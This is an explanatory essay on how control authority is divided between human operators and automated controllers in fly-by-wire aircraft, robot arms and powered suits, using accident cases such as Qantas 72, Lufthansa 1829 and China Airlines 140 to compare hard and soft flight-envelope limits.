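# Control authority when a machine can override its operator in cockpits, powered suits and robots

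## What control authority is and how a machine can take it

Control authority is how far, how fast and with what priority a person or a machine can move a controlled system such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a powered suit. If a cable or rod connects the handle to the moving part, the operator (the person giving commands) has nearly all the authority, limited by the operator's strength and how far the handle can move. If a computer sits between them, its designers decide how authority is divided, and the same pull on the handle can produce full motion, reduced motion or none. A lockout occurs when the operator's input no longer has any useful effect. An override occurs when one party's command prevails over the other's. Either party can override the other, so the term is unclear unless it specifies whose command prevails.

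### From the hand to the motion

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick has no mechanical connection to the tail. When the pilot pulls it, sensors at its base convert the movement into an electrical signal. The flight control computer uses that signal, along with airspeed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which stalls the wing if it is too large), to calculate how far the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, should move. Hydraulic actuators then move them. As the nose rises, other sensors measure the change, and the computer corrects its command many times a second.

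A remotely controlled robot arm has the same chain, with a joystick at one end and electric motors at the other. In a powered exoskeleton, a worn frame whose motors apply force to the wearer's joints, the limb that gives the command is also the limb that the motor moves. The wearer can push against the frame without going through the computer, and the frame can push back just as directly.

A machine can intervene at several points between the operator's input and the resulting motion. A motor can stiffen the stick, which changes the operator's command before any sensor reads it. The computer can alter the signal between the sensor and the actuator. A second actuator, on another surface, can cancel the motion produced by the first. The mode logic, the part of the software that determines which commands reach the actuators, can cut the operator out. At each of these points the computer relies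 on measured values, so if the angle-of-attack sensor sticks, the computer responds to the stuck reading instead of the aircraft's actual angle of attack.

### Five forms of intervention

1. *Limiting the input.* The operator's command passes up to a bound and no further. Pilots can engage the thrust reversers on a jet engine only once a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground, an example from Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.
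2. *Mixing it with the machine's own.* An assistive robot arm adds its own motion towards a cup to the motion its user commands with a joystick.
3. *Opposing it through another actuator.* On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS turned the whole tailplane to push the nose down while the pilots pulled the column to raise it.
4. *Replacing it for a time.* A fighter's ground-collision system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then gives the stick back to the pilot.
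5. *Refusing to disengage.* An autopilot stays connected when the pilot pushes on the column to break it off.

The operator loses authority differently in each case, as a little algebra shows. Here $u_h$ is the operator's command, $u_m$ is the machine's, and $u$ is the command that reaches the actuator.

Limiting caps the operator's command $u_h$ at a bound, so $u = \min(u_h, u_{max})$. This locks the operator out in only one direction, because pulling harder past the bound has no effect but easing off still works. The bound may be a hard limit, which the operator cannot exceed in the current mode, or a soft limit, which the operator can exceed with deliberate extra effort. If the computer calculates $u_{max}$ from a sensor, a sensor error moves the bound.

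Mixing usually means taking a weighted sum of the user's command $u_h$ and the machine's command $u_m$, $u = (1-a)\,u_h + a\,u_m$, where the weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The rule that sets $a$ is called the arbitration. If the user steers left at 10 cm/s, the machine commands 10 cm/s to the right, and $a$ is 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 cm/s. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes a common version in which software predicts the user's goal from the joystick and raises the machine's weight as its confidence in the prediction grows. A confident but wrong prediction therefore leaves the user with the least influence when a correction matters most. Engineers often call such arrangements shared control, though *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found little consensus on what the term covers.

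When the machine opposes the operator, it leaves $u_h$ unchanged. The two commands travel through separate channels and combine only in the vehicle's motion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full back stick produces 10 units of nose-up effect and the tailplane adds one unit of nose-down effect every second. After ten seconds, full back stick only holds the nose level, and after eleven the nose drops, even though the stick and elevator still work. The tailplane moves more slowly than the elevator but overpowers it because it keeps moving.

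Replacement sets $u = u_m$ between two moments, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The machine's authority is total but brief, and it matters most whether a timer, the machine's own sensors or a signal from the operator sets $t_2$. Refusing to disengage means that $t_2$ does not come when the operator calls for it. "Refusing" is shorthand for disconnect logic that the designers wrote to hold or that a fault keeps from releasing. This form can accompany any of the other four.

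Banik and Hovakimyan quantify this last form in a theoretical model, which no fielded system uses. At each time step either the human or the machine holds control, and each may attempt a takeover. Control passes from the human to the machine only if both request the change. When the machine holds control and only the human requests a change, the human succeeds with probability $p$. If $p$ is one half at every step and the machine makes no request, the human still has a one-in-eight chance of being locked out after three attempts. The model is meant to represent systems in which the human has the higher authority, so a human with that authority may still face a delay in regaining control.

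### Rule-based machines, learned machines and hardsuits

Most fielded systems of these kinds, including MCAS, are rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote the conditions under which the machine acts and what it then does. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, so engineers can't point to a line of code that determines its response to a given input. Whether a controller is rule-based or learned doesn't determine how much authority it has. A few lines of rules may have enough authority to bring down an airliner if they command a powerful actuator, while a learned controller may have very little if a limiter tightly restricts its output. Many robots combine the two approaches, using a trained model that estimates the user's goal and a written formula that blends the user's commands with the machine's.

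The distinction between a rule and a learned controller does change how an inspector checks the machine. An inspector can read a rule and ask what happens when its sensor fails. With a learned controller, the inspector depends much more on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

The word "hardsuit" has no settled engineering meaning. In science fiction it means sealed, powered armour, as in the Japanese animated series *Bubblegum Crisis* (1987). In diving it means a rigid suit that keeps the wearer at surface pressure in deep water. The diver generally bends the joints of such a suit by muscle, so it has no elbow motor that could overpower an arm. A working list of exoskeleton terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2017), includes powered, passive, soft and hybrid devices but not hardsuits. It does include "backdriveability", the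 ease with which a wearer can move a joint against its motor, which comes close to measuring the wearer's share of authority.

From here on, "hardsuit" means a rigid powered exoskeleton that covers the full body. Such a suit could in principle apply any of the five forms to a wearer who cannot get out quickly.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

"Authority" also has a legal sense, and a person can easily have legal authority without physical authority. The captain of an airliner is in command of the flight by law, but cannot overcome the tailplane if it has a greater effect on pitch than the elevator.

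Control authority, ability and responsibility are distinct. Control authority is the share of the motion that a party's commands can govern. Ability is what a party needs to use that share well, including skill, strength, time and information. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. Eding Yi's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (World Economic Forum, 2026) separates a machine's capacity to make a decision from its permission to make it. Yi adds that a person can be formally responsible while lacking the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. The article proposes a framework for air taxis and reports no accident data, but the 737 MAX fits that description. The plane's MCAS function relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and as Shneiderman recounts, the manual did not mention the function and nobody had trained the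 pilots to switch it off. The pilots were responsible for the outcome without knowing that MCAS existed, so they could not have had calibrated trust in it, meaning reliance that matches what a system can do in the situation at hand.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. A pilot who has fainted keeps full authority over the stick but cannot use it. If a sensor fails, a pilot who notices may be able to save the aircraft but lack the authority to do so because of a hard limit. A reasonable design rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. This rule is hard to follow because ability can disappear in a second, while authority stays as the designers assigned it.

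Ability also includes knowing who has control. If the pilot believes the autopilot is flying after it has disconnected, nobody is flying. The opposite error is for both to act as if they had control, so that they compete to control the same motion.

### What a scale of automation leaves out

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remotely operated underwater machines, introduced the best-known way of describing how work is divided between person and machine. It sets out ten levels of automation. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it offers fewer, and at level 4 it suggests just one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At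 level 7 it acts first and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation levels with four, one for each function that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can be at a different level on each. In stall protection, for example, the four functions are measuring the angle of attack, working out the margin to a stall, choosing to lower the nose and moving the elevator. A stall warning automates the first two and leaves the others to the pilot. The model's main criterion for evaluating a design is its effect on human performance,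 and the secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

Shneiderman objects that the ladder of automation levels implies each gain in automation costs the person some control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. He also reports that by 2000 Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. Shneiderman's objection is sound for cameras and powered wheelchairs, where the machine does a great deal and the user still directs it. But measuring how much control a person has doesn't determine whose command takes effect when the person and the machine conflict.

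Two machines can both be at level 7, acting and then informing the operator, but differ in how they release control. One releases it when the operator pulls hard for half a second, while the other holds on until its own sensors indicate that the danger is over. A faulty sensor would make the first machine a nuisance but could make the second fatal. The scale doesn't specify whether the operator's or the machine's command takes effect when they conflict, for how long, or how the episode ends. Level 6 comes closest because it includes a veto, but the operator can use it only before the action starts.

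Research on adaptive automation covers part of this gap with the term "invocation authority", meaning the power to change the automation. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* treats this power as a separate variable, which may lie with the operator, with the computer, or with both through mutual suggestion and approval. The term does not cover what happens when control returns to the operator. On one experimental manipulator of the late 1970s, the operator could take control back by pulling on the control stick, but the arm had moved in the meantime and no longer matched the stick's position. The software needed a separate transitional state to realign the two.

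### The basic dilemma

A machine needs to be able to override its operator to save an unconscious pilot, but it also needs to yield at times so that someone can correct it when its sensors are wrong.

In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to argue that a machine should sometimes take authority on its own initiative. Much writing on human-centred automation holds that the human must have final authority, but they argue that whether this principle is correct depends on context. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) makes a similar case for cars, where a driver who has misread the situation may act wrongly as a result. Both works are analytical and do not rest on service records.

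A crude calculation shows why context matters. Suppose that in a fraction $r$ of conflicts the operator is wrong or incapable and the machine is right, and that in the rest the operator is right and the machine is wrong. A machine that always yields fails in a fraction $r$ of conflicts, and one that never yields fails in $1-r$. If both kinds of error are equally bad, never yielding is better whenever $r$ exceeds one half. But $r$ depends on the situation. It is close to 1 when the ground is approaching and the stick has not moved for several seconds, and close to 0 when two angle-of-attack sensors disagree and the pilot is pulling hard against the machine. A good rule would distinguish these cases, but the machine can do so only through its sensors, one of which may be causing the problem.

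The operator's resistance is a second source of evidence. Unconscious pilots do not usually fight the controls, so sustained force on the stick is some reason for the machine to give way. It is not proof, because a disoriented pilot can pull firmly in the wrong direction and a slumped body can lean on the stick. Airbus and Boeing have long weighed this evidence differently. Airbus favours limits that the pilot cannot override in normal operation, while Boeing favours limits that the pilot can overcome by pulling harder.

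## Flight computers that limit the pilot's stick

Airbus put hard limits into the A320 in 1988 and into every airliner it has designed since. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with soft limits. Both systems are rule-based. The main difference is that, in normal operation, a pilot who reaches a limit and pulls harder can exceed it in the 777 but not in the A320.

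### What an Airbus sidestick commands

When everything works, an Airbus flies in a mode called normal law. In this mode, a pilot who pulls the sidestick is requesting a load factor rather than setting an elevator angle. Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight and 2 g when everyone on board feels twice as heavy. The computers move the elevators as needed to produce the requested load factor. If the pilot lets the stick return to centre, the computers hold the flight path and trim the tailplane automatically.

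Strictly, the pull sets a target for a mixture of load factor and pitch rate. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017), in *Design and piloted simulator evaluation of adaptive safe flight envelope protection algorithm*, write the mixture as

$$C^* = n_z + \frac{V}{g}\,\dot\theta$$

where $n_z$ is the load factor at the pilot's seat, $\dot\theta$ is the rate at which the nose rises, $V$ is the airspeed and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. They also list the bounds that the software places around the pilot's commands.

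| Quantity | Bound in normal law | What the stick does near it |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps and gear up | More deflection adds nothing |
| Pitch attitude | 15° nose down to 30° nose up | More deflection adds nothing |
| Bank | 67° | Commands a roll rate up to 33°, then a bank angle |
| Angle of attack | A maximum that depends on the flap setting | Commands the angle of attack itself |
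| Speed | Near the maximum operating speed | Cannot cancel an automatic nose-up demand |

The 67-degree bank limit is about the steepest bank at which the aircraft can hold its height in a turn within the 2.5 g load limit. A level turn at bank angle $\phi$ needs a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$, which is 2.56 at 67 degrees.

Near the stall, the stick changes its meaning. Suppose a pilot sees a hillside, pulls fully back and holds the stick there. At first the stick requests 2.5 g. As the aircraft climbs and slows, its angle of attack rises past a threshold, $\alpha_{prot}$, and from then on the stick's position sets the angle of attack:

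$$\alpha_{cmd} = \alpha_{prot} + s\,(\alpha_{max} - \alpha_{prot})$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 with the stick centred to 1 with it fully back. If $\alpha_{prot}$ were 12 degrees and $\alpha_{max}$ 15 degrees (invented values), pulling the stick halfway back would give 13.5 degrees and pulling it fully back would give 15. Since $\alpha_{max}$ is slightly below the stall angle, the pilot gets nearly all the lift the wing can produce without having to judge by feel how close the stall is. A related function can add engine thrust. If the aircraft keeps slowing, the computers lower the nose even with the stick fully back.

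This protection caps the pilot's command and can also issue a nose-down command of its own. A pilot who is already pulling the stick fully back cannot add any more nose-up input in response.

The pilot can't feel these limits through the stick. In an A320, springs resist a given deflection with the same force whether or not the computers are limiting the command. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021), in *Flying by Feeling*, classify this as a form of shared control in which the pilot can't control how the computers combine their input with the pilot's. They argue that this can distort the pilot's sense of what a given stick movement will do.

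### How the protections fall away

The full set of limits applies only in normal law. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes two other levels, with less protection, on the A330, a larger relative of the A320. Certain failures, or combinations of them, put the aircraft into alternate law, in which the computers no longer protect against a high angle of attack and apply some other limits using different logic. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, no limits apply, and the pilots trim the tailplane with a hand wheel.

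Alternate law has more than one version. Lombaerts and colleagues describe one that drops the bank and angle-of-attack limits and keeps only the load-factor limit. Van Baelen and colleagues simulated one that loses only the angle-of-attack protection. Airbus states that normal-law protections remain after any single failure, but that certain multiple failures can remove some or all of them.

Pilots can also take the aircraft out of normal law by switching off enough of the air data units or flight control computers that the software can no longer maintain it. This gives the crew an indirect way to override the limits. They have to work out that a limit is causing the trouble, know which switches remove it and have time to reach them.

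Losing the protections is also dangerous, because a pull on the stick that is safe in normal law can stall the aircraft in alternate law. In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330, lost reliable airspeed data over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and reverted to a lower control law. The startled pilot pitched the nose up steeply, and without angle-of-attack protection the aircraft stalled. Everyone on board died. Van Baelen and colleagues list the crew's poor awareness of the active mode among the contributing factors, and note that the pilots wrongly believed they were flying too fast.

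AirAsia flight 8501, an A320, crashed in 2014. A fault in the system that limits rudder travel, and the crew's attempts to deal with it, disconnected the autopilot and left the aircraft in a mode with fewer protections. Neither pilot made a correcting input for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft had banked to 54 degrees. It then entered a prolonged stall, and nobody survived.

The hard limits were partly or wholly absent when the aircraft stalled, so neither accident is simple evidence against them. But both accidents show a risk of relying on such limits. The pilots lost the protection while instruments were failing and warnings were sounding, and they had to notice the loss from displays and sounds alone.

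### The 777 and limits that yield to force

The 777 has a conventional column and wheel. As the aircraft nears a limit, motors and springs make the controls heavier. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, for instance, the wheel pushes back against a pilot who tries to roll further. Lombaerts and colleagues explain that the pilot can take the aircraft past the limit by applying more than a set level of force.

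According to Aviation Today (1999), sounds and displays warn the pilot in a dive towards terrain and the control column becomes harder to pull, but a pilot who thinks it necessary can still pull 5 g. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to carry 2.5 g without permanent damage and 3.75 g, one and a half times that load, for at least a few seconds without failing. A pull of 5 g could therefore break the aircraft. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft evaluation for the US Air Line Pilots Association, accepted that risk, arguing that hitting a mountain would damage the structure more than overloading it would.

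With a soft limit, the pilot can also feel the column grow heavier as a boundary nears and the computer acts on it. An Airbus pilot has to read the same facts from a display. But a soft limit also demands more of the pilot, who must decide within seconds whether exceeding it is worth the risk and, if so, judge by feel how far to go.

### China Airlines 006 and what it supports

Defenders of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006. On 19 February 1985 this Boeing 747SP, an older design without fly-by-wire limits, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when one engine lost power. The autopilot could not hold the aircraft straight as it slowed, and the captain, occupied with the engine, did not correct the growing bank. The 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet in two and a half minutes. The crew recovered at roughly 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had experienced loads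 of around 5 g. The pull-out bent the wings and the aircraft lost parts of its tail, but everyone survived. Defenders of soft limits argue that a 2.5 g software limit would have prevented the captain from pulling hard enough to save the aircraft.

The usual reply is that an aircraft with Airbus limits would not have reached such a dive. The bank limit would have stopped the roll at 67 degrees, and the pitch and speed protections would have acted against the dive. This reply is good for the accident as it happened, but weaker for an upset that begins with something the limits cannot prevent, such as a violent gust or a failed control surface.

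One can also ask whether the recovery needed 5 g at all. If an aircraft pulls out of a dive of angle $\gamma$ at constant speed $V$ and constant load factor $n$, it loses a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

Pulling out of a 60-degree dive at 200 metres per second takes about 1,170 metres of height at 2.5 g and 480 metres at 5 g. The harder pull saves roughly 700 metres, enough to decide whether an aircraft clears a ridge. Flight 006 levelled off about 2,900 metres above the sea, so on these rough figures 2.5 g might well have been enough. But the real speed and dive angle kept changing, and nobody can rerun the accident with another control law. The case is clearer evidence that a pilot can exceed the design load and survive than that this pilot had to exceed it. The damage to the tail is also a reason not to treat a 5 g pull as a safe reserve,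 since slightly more damage could have left the crew without pitch control.

The case for hard limits rests on emergencies in which the pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance at once and has no time to find it by feel. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds and landed in the Hudson River. In the last 150 feet it flew slowly enough for the angle-of-attack protection to act, so the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But US investigators found that the software also gave him less nose-up movement than he commanded just before touchdown.

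Airbus claims that loss-of-control accidents are 89% lower for the latest generations of airliners with flight envelope protection. But those generations also differ from earlier ones in engines, displays, warnings and training, so the figure at most supports having some protection over none. It can't show whether hard limits do better than soft ones, because Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected types.

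### Letting the pilot feel the limit

A compromise would keep the hard limit but let the pilot feel it through a motor in the sidestick. Van Baelen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built three versions and tested each in a simulator with A320-like dynamics. All three left the protections unchanged and added only haptic (touch) feedback.

In the first version, the stick gave a single tick when the aircraft left its safe region, stiffened as the limit came closer, shook at low speed and shifted its neutral point to show the correction needed. Eleven Airbus pilots flew approaches with and without these cues. In one scenario, a sudden change of wind forced them to recover close to the limits, and in the other, ice built up on the wings. The pilots liked the system, but their performance, safety margin and workload did not change significantly.

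The second version gave only vibrations, in a sawtooth pattern so that the pilot could feel which way to correct. Twenty-four pilots with private or light-aircraft licences flew four runs with the vibrations and four without, half of them starting with the vibrations. The average height lost in recovering from the wind was about the same, at 286 metres with the vibrations and 294 without. Pilots who started with the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but the statistical analysis did not confirm this, so the paper's advice to use vibrations in training has little evidence behind it.

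*Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 36 pilots. One group's stick stiffened against harmful movements and moved itself towards the position that would bring the aircraft back from the flight envelope limit. On the first run, pilots with this guidance lost an average of 316 metres of altitude, against 394 for pilots with no feedback and 400 for those with vibrations. The guided pilots also did clearly better than the vibration group on how far and for how long they exceeded the angle-of-attack limit, but their advantage over pilots with no feedback on this measure was not statistically significant.

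Pilots who benefited from the guidance also came to depend on it. When the researchers switched it off after four runs, performance worsened at once, and pilots commented that information was missing. The group that never had guidance eventually reached a similar level of safety through practice alone. The researchers concluded that an aircraft with force feedback should always supply it. That is hard to guarantee, because a failure that removes the protections may also remove the data used to calculate the forces. If a false reading triggered the protection, the stick would also push the pilot's hand in the wrong direction, although the pilot would at least feel what the computer was doing.

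Pilots who feel the stick move may also not know why, because touch conveys little about the reason. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues developed symbols for the cockpit display to address this problem.

That need for an explanation also came up in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *FAA Fly-By-Wire Research Program* (Lotterio, McMahon and colleagues, 2016). Five test pilots flew a simulated twin-aisle airliner at Calspan, a flight research company. Some tests added a "flat zone" at the end of the stick's travel, where moving the stick further had no effect. The pilots preferred a stick shaker, which warned them but left them full authority, even though they could then exceed the limit by accident.

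Other tests used a more automated aircraft with hard limits on angle of attack and speed. The pilots followed small upward or downward steps in pitch or flight path until the protection intervened. Three pilots scored the effectiveness of the speed limits between 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, but their scores for predictability ranged from 1 to 5. One pilot gave predictability a 1 on every run, and the highest predictability scores came from a pilot who more often flew aircraft with hard limits.

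The pilots' comments explain the spread. One pilot warned that crews would not trust automation they could not predict. Another asked for a red light to show when the protection was active, after it stopped him short of an angle of attack he thought was safe. He later asked about an intervention at 5 degrees, "What is it saving me from?" An intervention that the operator judges unnecessary or too early, like this one, is called a nuisance activation.

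The simulator did not move, the displays were not designed for the system, and the aircraft followed neither Airbus's nor Boeing's control laws, so the study doesn't show how many line pilots would object to an A320. Its more useful finding is that a limit can prevent nearly every excess and still leave the pilot unable to predict what the aircraft will do. The difference between pilots also suggests that familiarity helps, although three people are far too few to measure by how much.

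### When the limit itself is wrong

All these experiments relied on the limit being set correctly. Lombaerts and colleagues point out that Airbus's limits are fixed in advance for a healthy aircraft. Ice on the wings lowers the angle at which they stall, so an iced aircraft could stall before reaching the programmed maximum, even if every sensor is correct. They built a simulated system that keeps re-estimating the safe limits in flight from a physical model of the aircraft, and they report that it considerably helped airline crews flying difficult approaches in a Delft simulator. Such a system makes the limits fit the aircraft better, but only if the measurements it uses are accurate.

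False measurements cause a more direct failure, in which a hard limit guards against a stall that is not happening.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear weather. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident that followed to a fault in one sensor unit combined with a gap in the flight control software, neither of which would have caused it alone.

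The A330 carries three air data inertial reference units, which turn raw sensor signals into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, the first unit began sending bursts of wrong values. Its processor had probably labelled one quantity's value as another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* says the unit mixed up altitude and angle of attack. The other two units worked normally throughout.

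Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain, Kevin Sullivan, took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings came and went, although the aircraft was close to neither condition. His airspeed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The messages on the screen identified a fault in the inertial half of the first unit but did not indicate that its air data, including the angle of attack, was also false.

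The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees. The false unit repeatedly reported 50.625 degrees, and the flight computers had a rule for rejecting such a value:

1. While the three measurements agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second departed sharply from the others, they ignored the live values and used a remembered one for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they went back to the live average.

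A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the computers read the data again. A second spike 1.2 seconds after the first arrived just as the stored value expired, so the computers used it in their calculation. A simple average of 50.6 and 2.1 degrees is about 26 degrees, while an A330 normally flies at an angle of attack between 1 and 10 degrees. Each spike was also too short for the computers to reject the unit entirely.

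At 12:42:27 the computers acted on the false value. According to Flight Safety Australia, the angle-of-attack protection and a separate function meant to stop the nose from pitching up combined to command 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, close to the most the system could order. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

Sullivan pulled back immediately, but for about two seconds his stick had no effect. The software had locked him out, even though the stick and elevators worked and his judgement was correct. Flight Safety Australia says he first pulled fully back, whereas the ATSB describes the recorded inputs as moderate. The difference matters little for the outcome, because the recorded elevator position did not follow the stick at first.

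The aircraft lost 150 feet in those two seconds and 690 feet in all. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened. At 12:45:08, while the crew were working through the fault messages, the aircraft dropped again, less violently, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

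After the second pitch-down, repeated computer faults put the aircraft into alternate law. The faulty unit kept producing spikes until landing, but the nose did not drop again, probably because alternate law has no angle-of-attack protection for the spikes to trigger. If so, losing that protection made the aircraft safer. The crew were unsure of the aircraft's state and thought they were in direct law. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed less than an hour after the second drop.

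Airbus told Flight Safety Australia that it is committed to ensuring that the crew has ultimate control. Sullivan called the event a "psychotic takeover". He said that nothing in his airline training had helped him that day, and he credited his years as a naval pilot. He stopped flying in 2016 because of post-traumatic stress.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus instructed A330 crews who saw the same fault message to switch off both halves of the affected unit. European and Australian regulators later made the procedure compulsory. Airbus then changed the software. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that the new version dropped the 1.2-second memory, checked the three values more closely for disagreement and oscillation, and rejected a faulty air data source for the rest of the flight. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

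This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the gap had caused an A330 or A340 to move. The ATSB judged that rate to be within what certification allowed for a failure of this severity, and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. However, reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development in 1991 and 1992 had all failed to reveal the gap, and the investigators concluded that the process had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. The A330 compared three sensors, while MCAS relied on one, but the comparison still let a false value through for two brief moments.

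### Two sensors that agreed on a wrong answer

Rejecting the sensor reading that differs from the others works only if most of the sensors are right. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321, flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich, was climbing when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place. Their readings matched, so the computers used them and rejected the third vane's reading, which was correct.

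Airbus's protection begins at a smaller angle of attack as Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number increased, this threshold fell to the frozen reading, which was not high in itself. The computers then treated the aircraft as close to a stall and lowered the nose near 31,000 feet. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off, and the captain had to hold the stick back continuously to maintain altitude.

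The crew exchanged messages with the airline's engineers and then switched off one of the air data units. This put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the protection and gave them normal control again. They continued to Munich and nobody was hurt.

In December 2014, the European Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive warning of a worse possibility, in which blocked vanes caused the protection to command a continuing nose-down movement that even full back stick could not stop. A descent can also raise the Mach number, which lowers the threshold further and keeps the protection active. The directive told crews who saw the warning signs to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two, which made the Lufthansa crew's improvised solution a standard way for pilots to override the computer.

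Lufthansa Flight 1829 supports soft limits more strongly than the Qantas pitch-downs do. The pitch-downs were over before most people could have done anything, but the Lufthansa crew knew for minutes that something was wrong and could not correct it by pulling harder. With a soft limit, a strong pull would probably have been enough, and the crew would not have needed to know which unit to switch off. False data can still upset an aircraft with soft limits. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up by itself and gained about 3,000 feet because a faulty unit supplied false accelerations. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered.

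### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320, flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in cruise without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little altitude. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

In its early analysis, Airbus suspected one of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands from the stick or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, and said that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data inside it. The event differs from the two before it because it involved neither a misread sensor nor a pilot's input that met a hard limit. The suspected fault was in a computer that every command has to pass through, whichever kind of limit the designers choose.

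On 28 November the European agency issued an emergency directive covering the affected computers. The agency called their malfunction a possible contributing factor and warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix before returning to normal service. Most received an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed different hardware. By 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

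The speed of that response reflects the possible consequences more than certainty about the cause. The manufacturer gave the radiation explanation within a month of the event, and the directive described even the computer's role as provisional. Stray particles were also suspected in the Qantas case, but after three years of investigation the ATSB could not determine what had triggered the faulty unit.

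## Automation that opposes the pilot through another control

On Qantas 72, the captain and the computers gave conflicting commands to the same elevators. A pilot can lose control even when the elevators follow the column exactly, because the tailplane also controls pitch and can overpower them.

Both systems in this section, an Airbus autopilot and Boeing's MCAS, were rule-based. The evidence about how they failed comes from accident investigations, while the evidence for Boeing's redesign comes mostly from analysis, simulators and test flights.

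### How the stabilizer overpowers the elevator

The tailplane, or horizontal stabilizer, is a small wing that pivots as a whole, with the elevators along its rear edge. The pilot moves the elevators with the column to make quick corrections. The stabilizer moves slowly and then holds its position. Its setting, called trim, determines the speed at which the aircraft flies steadily with no force on the column.

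Suppose a computer moves the stabilizer $i$ degrees nose-down from its trimmed position. To keep the aircraft level, the pilot needs a nose-up elevator angle of roughly

$$\delta = k\,i$$

where $k$ is the number of degrees of elevator needed to balance one degree of stabilizer. The elevator can travel only as far as $\delta_{max}$, so the pilot runs out of elevator when $i$ reaches $\delta_{max}/k$. With invented values of 2 for $k$ and 15 degrees for $\delta_{max}$, that happens at 7.5 degrees. Flying faster doesn't help much, because the faster air strengthens both surfaces about equally.

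On a 737, an artificial feel system makes the column heavier as the aircraft speeds up and as the pilot pulls further. Holding the nose up against a badly trimmed stabilizer therefore takes a great deal of strength, and the pilot may become too tired to keep pulling.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was approaching Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds power and commands a climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot without leaving that mode. The first officer pushed the column forward to land, while the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up to climb.

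As the first officer pushed the column forward, the autopilot kept adding nose-up trim to offset him, until the stabilizer had moved from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12, close to its limit. In many modes a firm push on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but the designers had blocked that in go-around mode near the ground.

The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, which stopped it from adding more trim but left the stabilizer where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic function added thrust to protect it from a stall. The engines hung below the wings, so the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and tried to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

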